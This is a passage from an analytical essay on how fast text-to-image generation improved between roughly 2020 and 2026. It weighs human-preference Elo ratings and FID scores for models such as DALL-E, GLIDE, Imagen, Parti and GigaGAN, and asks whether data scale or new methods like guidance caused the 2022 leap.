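Even the middle comparison, between DALL-E and GLIDE, depends on settings. DALL-E was compared with DF-GAN at its normal temperature of 1.0, but GLIDE's 87% comes from a lower temperature, at which DALL-E did better against GLIDE. At 1.0, with CLIP picking DALL-E's pictures, GLIDE won 89% of the votes for realism and 71% for captions, which raises its lead to 363 and 155 points. At the same temperature, when the team also put GLIDE's pictures through DALL-E's compressor, GLIDE's share of the realism votes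 fell to 72% and its lead to 164 points.

Ties also affect the ratings, since each one counted as half a win in the GLIDE tests. If raters call a fifth of the pairs ties and split the rest nine to one, the better model gets 82% of the wins, a lead of 263 points. If only the decided votes counted, it would get 90% and lead by 382 points. Tests with and without ties can therefore give quite different ratings for the same difference in quality.

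Large leads are also harder to measure, because one extra vote in a hundred adds about 7 points near an even split but about 20 between 90% and 91%. The comparison of DALL-E 2 with GLIDE is the most precise link because the vote was close to even. Its margin of error runs from about −29 to +14 points for realism and from −54 to −12 for caption match, so the version OpenAI tested is very unlikely to have been a large improvement on either question.

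If the test conditions were the same, the production version of DALL-E 2 scored about 30 points higher than GLIDE for realism and 22 points higher for captions, according to OpenAI's figures. At the average pace of progress from DF-GAN to GLIDE, a 30-point gain would have taken about three weeks, but DALL-E 2 arrived four months after GLIDE.

Elo also assumes that quality is one-dimensional, so that if raters prefer GLIDE to DALL-E and DALL-E to DF-GAN, the two margins can be added. But people who dislike DF-GAN's distorted shapes are reacting to a different fault from people who dislike DALL-E's blur. A direct comparison of GLIDE with DF-GAN would have tested the assumption, but nobody in these studies ran one. The comparisons also leave out artistic styles, because all the tests used MS-COCO captions.

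### Was progress faster after 2022?

A lasting change in the rate of improvement could matter more than any single step, so the test includes the years after 2022. Measured by FID, the fast period was short. The zero-shot record fell by 41% in the six months from GLIDE to Parti, but DeepFloyd IF, ten months after Parti, improved on it by only 8%. Many later models scored worse.

| Model | Published | FID on MS-COCO |
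|---|---|---|
| Parti | Jun 2022 | 7.23 |
| Simple diffusion | Jan 2023 | 8.3 |
| GigaGAN | Mar 2023 | 9.09 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Apr 2023 | 6.66 |
| ParaDiffusion | Nov 2023 | 9.64 |
| SiD-LSG | Jun 2024 | 8.15 |

Several of these scores come from OpenCodePapers' *text to image generation on coco*, a collection of published results. If FID had kept falling as fast as it did from GLIDE to Parti, it would have reached its floor of 2.47, the score of real photographs, within about a year of Parti. The metric therefore had little room left to show a lasting acceleration, and these scores don't show that image generation stopped improving in 2022.

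Researchers had also begun to pursue other goals, such as generating a picture in a single step (SiD-LSG) or from a paragraph-long prompt (ParaDiffusion). The ParaDiffusion paper, *Paragraph-to-Image Generation with Information-Enriched Diffusion Model* (2023), argues that FID may not be a suitable measure of picture quality and that human ratings are more authoritative.

By then, differences in measurement were as large as the progress itself. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 9.22 in *Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (2023), with 250 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 3.0. Xu and colleagues had measured 17.9 for the closely related version 1.4. That gap of almost 9 points is wider than the improvement from GLIDE to Parti. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* compares its model with one of similar size, FiTv2-XL/2, a 2024 system with 759 million parameters and an FID of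 27.88. That score is about the same as the first DALL-E's, but it does not mean that image generation had returned to its early 2021 level.

Human ratings allow a rough test of the first year or so. From DF-GAN to GLIDE, ratings for caption match rose by about 280 to 450 points a year, depending on the correction for majority votes. If that pace had continued after April 2022, the best model of July 2023 should have beaten DALL-E 2 in roughly 88% to 96% of comparisons. But Lee and colleagues' HEIM study found no model available by then that matched captions better than DALL-E 2. This suggests a slowdown, at least among the models outsiders could test. The test is imperfect because HEIM left out Imagen and its raters judged pictures one at a time.

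Tests of difficult prompts suggest that progress accelerated later. On both Alexander's five scenes and Davis's 17 prompts, the biggest improvements came between late 2024 and mid-2025.

Pass-or-fail tests can make steady progress look sudden, though. Suppose a model draws a scene correctly in 2% of its pictures. With ten tries, it has an 18% chance of at least one success. If its rate rises to 20%, that chance rises to 89%. A model could therefore improve for years while failing nearly every prompt and then pass most of them within a few months. These prompts also have no results from before 2022, so they can't show whether the pace changed when diffusion models took over.

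Newer benchmarks have the same gap. GenEval and similar tests of prompt fidelity appeared after the shift to diffusion, and developers can train for them. Semantic object accuracy covers the GAN years, but the published comparison ends with LAFITE. Running it on GLIDE, DALL-E 2 and their successors would extend the record, but it measures only whether the right objects appear, so it would miss most of what Alexander requested in his prompts.

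Public leaderboards come closer to what is needed because they test new models the same way as earlier ones. Visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt and vote for one, and the site turns the votes into ratings much like Elo. But a leaderboard that opened after 2022 can only show the rate of progress after the shift to diffusion models. To detect a change in that rate, its operators would have to add DF-GAN, XMC-GAN and the first DALL-E, or at least copies of them.

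The chain of human votes gives a rough standard for such a comparison. Realism ratings rose by about 390 to 530 points a year from DF-GAN to GLIDE. At 400 points a year, each year's best model would beat the previous year's ten times out of eleven. Leaderboard ratings would have to rise faster each year than they did in 2020 and 2021 to show that progress became permanently faster after the shift to diffusion.

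## Scale or new methods: what caused the gain

XMC-GAN was trained on about 82,000 captioned photographs. Parti, which Google presented 17 months later, drew on a collection of more than 4 billion pictures. Over the same months, researchers also adopted diffusion, guidance and stronger text encoders, so the improvement has at least two possible causes. If it came mostly from scale, meaning more data, larger networks and more computing, anyone who tracked those inputs might have predicted it, but new methods are harder to predict.

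### What went into each system

Most of these parameter counts and chip-days come from *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Kang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GigaGAN. The parameter counts leave out ready-made text encoders that developers kept frozen, such as Imagen's T5-XXL. XMC-GAN's count is inferred from the paper's statement that GigaGAN, with a billion parameters, is six times as large. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

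| System | Type | Training pictures with text | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMC-GAN | GAN | 82,000 | about 0.17 billion | – |
| DALL-E | autoregressive | 250 million | 12 billion | roughly equal to GLIDE's |
| GLIDE | diffusion | 250 million | 5.0 billion | roughly equal to DALL-E's |
| DALL-E 2 | diffusion | 250 million | 5.5 billion | – |
| Imagen | diffusion | 860 million | 3.0 billion | 4,755 TPUv4 days |
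| Parti | autoregressive | over 4 billion | 20 billion | at least 19,000 TPUv4 days (estimate) |
| Stable Diffusion | diffusion | about 2 billion | 0.9 billion | 6,250 A100 days |

The Parti figure is an estimate because the published one can't be right. Kang and colleagues give 320 TPUv4 days, but Parti's developers describe using 1,024 devices (16 × 64), which would reach that total in seven and a half hours. Training at that speed would have meant running nearly 17 steps a second, each on 8,192 images, with a 20-billion-parameter network.

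A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Parti saw 3.69 billion pictures of 1,024 tokens each, which gives

$$6 \times 20\ \text{billion} \times 1{,}024 \times 3.69\ \text{billion} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A TPUv4 chip can do at most about 275 trillion a second, so this would take roughly 19,000 chip-days even at top speed. Parti therefore used at least four times as much computing as Imagen to reach practically the same FID (7.23 against 7.27).

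The largest jump in data, about 3,000-fold, came between XMC-GAN and the first DALL-E, which both appeared in the same month. The extra data made it possible to draw unusual combinations, such as a tapir made of accordion. But it can't explain GLIDE's improvement over DALL-E. GLIDE cut the zero-shot FID by more than half with the same training images, about the same compute and fewer than half as many parameters.

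Imagen's base image network was slightly smaller than GLIDE's, with 2 billion parameters against 2.3 billion, and both were trained for 2.5 million steps on batches of 2,048 pictures. Google had more pictures, so Imagen's network went through its data only about six times, compared with about 20 for GLIDE's. The drop in FID from GLIDE's 12.24 to Imagen's 7.27 must therefore have come from a mix of more varied data, the text encoder, dynamic thresholding and better networks for enlarging the picture, but nobody published a test that separates all four.

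### Parti, the best case for scale

Parti is a much larger model similar to the first DALL-E. It uses the same grid of picture tokens but makes and predicts them differently.

Its compressor, ViT-VQGAN, is built from transformers and trained partly with a GAN loss, which helps keep the restored pictures sharp. Google's researchers first trained a small version with about 30 million parameters. Once the main model had learned to predict the tokens, they froze the part of the compressor that produces tokens and trained a much larger network, with about 600 million parameters, to turn them back into pixels. This improved the pictures without changing what the main model had learned. Another small network enlarges the result to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

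DALL-E handled the caption and the picture as one long sequence. Parti has a separate text encoder that reads the whole caption, and a decoder that predicts picture tokens while attending to the encoder's output. In early tests with 350 to 750 million parameters, this design had lower training loss and better picture quality than DALL-E-style models. The team then scaled up mainly by adding parameters to the decoder, which has 64 layers in the largest version, compared with 16 in the encoder.

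As Parti grew from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, its FID fell from 14.10 to 7.23, but the returns shrank quickly. FID fell by about 22% per doubling in size from 350 to 750 million parameters, 13% per doubling from there to 3 billion, and only 4% per doubling from 3 to 20 billion. The pattern is much the same for each score's distance from 2.47, the FID of real photographs.

FID probably understates the benefit of the last step. On PartiPrompts, a more varied set of about 1,600 prompts, raters clearly preferred the largest model for how well it matched text involving abstract ideas, world knowledge or written words. For fruit, vegetables and plants, the two largest versions were about equal. When asked for a blue Porsche 356, the 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean-looking car that never existed, and only the largest model drew the right one. The largest model also spelled "Welcome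 Friends!" correctly on a sign held by a kangaroo. Such prompts are rare in MS-COCO.

Scale clearly helped within the Parti family. It explains much less of the difference between Parti and DALL-E, because even the smallest Parti had about half DALL-E's FID with one thirty-fourth of the parameters. The small model was trained on more varied pictures, but it also had a better compressor and used guidance, which DALL-E lacked. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* says guidance significantly helped images match the text, especially for difficult prompts.

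Parti is stronger evidence that the gain did not require diffusion. It is an autoregressive model, and by June 2022, with guidance and enough computing, it had matched the best diffusion model on FID.

### Imagen's text encoder

Enlarging Imagen's text encoder, which was trained only on text, improved its pictures considerably more than enlarging its image network did. Saharia and colleagues trained versions of a 300-million-parameter diffusion model with different frozen text encoders: two sizes of BERT (an older Google language model), five sizes of T5, and CLIP's text encoder. For each version, they varied the guidance and plotted FID, which measures image quality, against CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the text. Larger T5 encoders improved both.

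That result comes from MS-COCO. The size of the image network also mattered on the harder prompts in DrawBench, where the 300-million-parameter models did so poorly that the team needed larger ones to compare the encoders.

It is also unclear whether to count the encoder as scale or as method. Connecting a frozen language model to an image generator was a new idea, at least at this size. But it worked because of the computing Google had already used to train T5, which Imagen's 4,755 chip-days don't include. CLIP played a similar role in several other systems. Part of the progress in text-to-image generation therefore came from the scale of models built for other projects, and a forecaster who looked only at the computing used for image models would have missed it.

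### What guidance was worth

The clearest test of size against method is Nichol and colleagues' comparison of GLIDE with its 300-million-parameter version, each with and without guidance. They trained both on the full dataset, so neither model had better data. The small model with guidance beat the large one without it by 52 Elo points on realism and 98 on matching the caption, which means raters would choose it about 57% and 64% of the time.

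Because the test covers all four combinations, it also shows what each change was worth at both settings of the other.

| Change | Realism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| Adding guidance to the small model | +160 | +207 |
| Adding guidance to the large model | +157 | +168 |
| Enlarging the model without guidance | +108 | +109 |
| Enlarging the model with guidance | +105 | +70 |

For realism, the effects of guidance and model size add together. Guidance accounts for about 60% of the total gain from the worst version to the best, and size for 40%. For caption match, guidance accounts for roughly two thirds of the gain, but here the effects overlap, so enlarging the model helped less once it had guidance.

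Guidance also took far less compute, needing a short extra period of training and two runs of the network per step. If every doubling in size adds the same number of points, matching the effect of guidance on realism would take a model nearly 40 times as large. This estimate extrapolates from only two model sizes, and Parti's shrinking returns suggest that the model might have to be even larger.

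These numbers also help to explain GLIDE's win over the first DALL-E. After DALL-E's compressor blurred its pictures, GLIDE led on realism by only about 115 points, less than the 157 it gained from guidance. Subtracting that gain would put the blurred GLIDE slightly behind a DALL-E whose best pictures CLIP had selected. This estimate is rough, because the figures come from separate tests and blurring may also hide some of what guidance adds. But it suggests that most of GLIDE's advantage came from guidance and a better way to preserve fine detail, both of which autoregressive models soon had.

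### Were GANs beaten or abandoned?

Diffusion and autoregressive models both scaled well. GANs are usually said to have disappeared because they did not scale well, since two competing networks are too unstable to train on huge, varied datasets. In *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, Gwern argues that nobody had shown this.

The main evidence is BigGAN. Besides ImageNet, its developers trained it on JFT-300M, a private Google dataset with about 300 times as many images, and also enlarged the network. If variety made GANs unstable, training should have failed almost immediately. Andrew Brock, BigGAN's lead author, saw no such failure, even though the team had not retuned the model. Gwern concludes that the instability came from training small networks on small datasets, which the discriminator can memorise, and that it fades with scale.

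In 2020 Gwern took part in a second test with Tensorfork, an informal group of hobbyists. They combined photographs, faces, anime and other collections into a dataset of about 110 million images. They trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on all of it, and neither model collapsed. Gwern later asked researchers, publicly and privately, for examples of large GAN runs that had failed, and received none. Brock said BigGAN had no successor because he had become interested in other work, not because of any problem with the model. By this account, GANs lost because the people who might have scaled them up moved on, and those who later had the computing power preferred other methods.

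The argument shows convincingly that the evidence against GANs was thin. Some of the papers people still cited in 2022 had tested networks on tiny pictures of handwritten digits. But a run that doesn't collapse can still produce bad pictures. Tensorfork's StyleGAN2 mostly produced vague blobs, and its BigGAN had a software bug and was far from fully trained. Neither these runs nor the one on JFT-300M used captions. People rarely publish failed experiments, so the lack of response to Gwern's request proves little.

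### StyleGAN-T and GigaGAN

In early 2023, two teams properly tested whether scale or new methods had caused the gain. Sauer and colleagues started from StyleGAN-XL, the GAN that had retaken the ImageNet record, and replaced its category labels with captions. In a small trial run, its zero-shot FID was a poor 51.88. A new generator lowered that to 45.10, and a new discriminator lowered it to 26.77. Rewarding the generator when its pictures matched their captions, as measured by CLIP, was a rough substitute for guidance and lowered the score to 20.52.

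Much deeper generators suffered mode collapse early in training. The StyleGAN-T team fixed this by giving about half the layers almost no influence at the start and letting that influence grow. They then scaled the model up to a billion parameters, trained it on 250 million captioned pictures, and saw no further instability. The final run took four weeks on 64 A100 chips, about a quarter of the computing used to train Stable Diffusion.

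At 64 by 64 pixels, StyleGAN-T had an FID of 7.30, just ahead of GLIDE's 7.40 and better than Stable Diffusion's 8.40. At 256 pixels, its FID worsened to 13.90, while Stable Diffusion's was 8.59. The team had used only about a tenth of its chip time for training at sizes above 64 pixels, so too little training of the layers that enlarge the image may explain much of the gap. They left open whether more training would close it. Like DALL-E 2, StyleGAN-T attached descriptions to the wrong objects and produced garbled text.

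GigaGAN came closer to the big diffusion models in computing, with 4,783 A100 days, about three quarters of Stable Diffusion's. Kang and colleagues first tried the simplest approach, making a captioned StyleGAN2 nearly six times as large, and the pictures got worse. They then added one technique at a time, with these results at 64 pixels:

| Version | Parameters | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with captions | 28 million | 29.91 |
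| The same, enlarged | 159 million | 34.07 |
| Small version, retuned | 26 million | 28.11 |
| Attention added | 59 million | 23.87 |
| Mismatched captions as extra fakes | 59 million | 21.66 |
| Adjustable filters and more layers | 162 million | 19.18 |
| CLIP loss | 162 million | 14.88 |
| Training at several scales, and a second discriminator based on CLIP | 164 million | 13.67 |
| Enlarged and trained for longer | 653 million | 9.18 |

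Several of these changes address instability or wasted capacity. Ordinary attention compares features by multiplying them, so a small change in the input can cause an arbitrarily large change in the result, which can make GAN training collapse. Kang and colleagues compared features by distance instead and reduced the influence of the attention layers.

The adjustable filters let the network vary its processing with the caption. A normal convolutional layer applies the same filter $K$ to every picture. GigaGAN stores a bank of $N$ filters and mixes them:

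$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i K_i$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to 1 and depend on the caption and the random input. With two filters, one prompt might produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so that the layer mostly uses the first filter, and another prompt might reverse them. Each layer mixes its filters only once, so the mixing adds capacity with little extra computation.

Another problem was that the generator's early layers, which should settle the layout, had become almost inactive regardless of the prompt. To address this, the team had the generator produce pictures at five sizes, from 4 to 64 pixels, and had the discriminator judge each separately. This hardly changed the FID but improved the match between pictures and captions.

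New techniques account for about two thirds of the overall percentage improvement in FID, and the last enlargement for a third. Enlarging the original network without the new techniques made it worse, which is evidence against the idea that GANs needed only scale. This doesn't quite refute Gwern, who based the argument on BigGAN and had also found that StyleGAN2 struggles with varied pictures. Nobody seems to have published a test of BigGAN with captions and billions of pictures.

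The finished GigaGAN had an FID of 9.09 at the usual 256 pixels, against 9.62 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 10.39 for DALL-E 2. It made a 512-pixel picture in 0.13 seconds. But Kang and colleagues wrote that its visual quality was not yet comparable to DALL-E 2's, and showed failures in realism and caption matching on prompts from OpenAI's paper. They also suspected that their FID overstated the model's quality.

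GANs could therefore scale, contrary to the usual explanation. But approaching the FID scores of 2022 took an extra year of research, much of it spent adapting ideas from diffusion models, and the GANs' images still looked worse.

### GANs and their rivals in 2025 and 2026

Neither GigaGAN nor StyleGAN-T showed that GANs improve steadily with size, since each was a single large model with a lot of individual tuning. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) tested this directly on ImageNet in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*. They built the generator and discriminator from transformers, trained them on compressed images and compared four sizes. Larger models consistently scored better, but only after two fixes. As in GigaGAN, the generator's early layers did almost nothing until they received their own training signal. The training settings also had to be adjusted for model size, because larger models often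 failed to train at all when every size used the same settings.

The team traced this second failure to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. More channels contribute to the output of a wider layer, so the same rate causes a larger change. The team therefore made the rate inversely proportional to the width, so a network with 1,280 channels would use 0.6 times the rate of one with 768.

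Their largest model had an FID of 2.18 at 256 pixels with a single run of the network. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, improved this to 1.56. They noticed that GANs producing a picture at several sizes often draw a different picture at each size, so they added a penalty for these differences. They no longer needed to lower the learning rate for larger generators. The table compares their model, CAT, with others they list.

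| Model | Type | Steps per picture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-H | GAN | 1 | 1.56 |
| iMF-XL | flow | 1 | 1.72 |
| xAR-H | autoregressive | 50 | 1.24 |
| RAE with DiT | diffusion | 250 | 1.13 |

GANs are thus close to the other families on ImageNet, but not ahead. W-Flow, a one-step model that is not a GAN, has an FID of 1.29. StyleGAN-XL's lead in early 2022 may also have been overstated. Hyun and colleagues mark its score as too favourable because its discriminator used networks trained on ImageNet, which can lower the FID by more than the improvement in the pictures justifies.

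In text-to-image generation, adversarial training has returned mostly as a way to speed up diffusion models. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used adversarial training alone to turn two large diffusion models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, into one-step generators. On 10,000 MS-COCO captions, both generators had better FIDs than the slower originals. But they started with the diffusion models' weights, so the difficult early learning had already happened without a discriminator. Stability was still a problem, because a plain transformer discriminator collapsed.

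Other methods also make generation fast, without using a discriminator. *TwinFlow* (2025) describes a one-step version of the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image that scores 0.86 on GenEval, the test of prompt fidelity, compared with 0.87 for the original, which runs the network 100 times. In *Self-Adversarial One Step Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026), six hours of extra training gave a one-step version a score of 0.89. Other researchers train one-step generators from scratch. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) traces these through MeanFlow, from 2025, and its successors. Speed is the clearest remaining reason to return to GANs, but there are now several other ways to achieve it.

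Autoregressive models have done better. Gwern describes two of the strongest image generators of 2026, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, as seemingly autoregressive, though the companies haven't published enough to confirm this. If Gwern is right, both belong to the same family as the first DALL-E, which makes it even less likely that the gain of 2022 depended on diffusion itself.

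### What could have been foreseen

Nobody has trained a GAN, an autoregressive model and a diffusion model on the same captioned pictures with the same amount of computing, and then tested each at several sizes with and without guidance or its nearest equivalent, so no one can say what percentage of the whole gain came from each cause. The evidence does support conclusions about some individual steps. Larger datasets explain most of the first DALL-E's range of subjects. New methods explain most of GLIDE's improvement over DALL-E, and guidance was probably the most important of them. For Imagen and Parti, the effects of scale and new methods can't be separated.

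The answers have different implications for forecasting. The growth in data was predictable in principle, since BigGAN was already training on 300 million pictures in 2018 and the web obviously held many more with captions. The quality of the resulting pictures was much harder to predict, because there were no zero-shot scores before 2021 and hardly any measurements of how image generators improved with more computing power. Someone could have predicted a text-to-image model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures without knowing whether its pictures would look like DALL-E's or Imagen's.

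Guidance could not have been predicted from trends in data or computing. According to Ramesh, even at OpenAI nobody on the team expected it to help as much as it did. But in May 2021, guidance more than halved the FID of a diffusion model on ImageNet. From then on, a specialist could reasonably have expected it to work with captions too, seven months before GLIDE and eleven before DALL-E 2. Imagen's improvement was also foreseeable, because large language models were already available and Gwern had pointed out in early May 2022 that DALL-E 2's text encoder was a weak spot.

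The timing of the leap probably had more to do with technical limits than with researchers neglecting GANs. Two later GANs, StyleGAN-T and GigaGAN, both encoded their prompts with CLIP and used it again in training, where it produced some of their largest gains. OpenAI released CLIP only in January 2021, so even a determined effort with GANs would probably not have produced similar pictures much before GLIDE.
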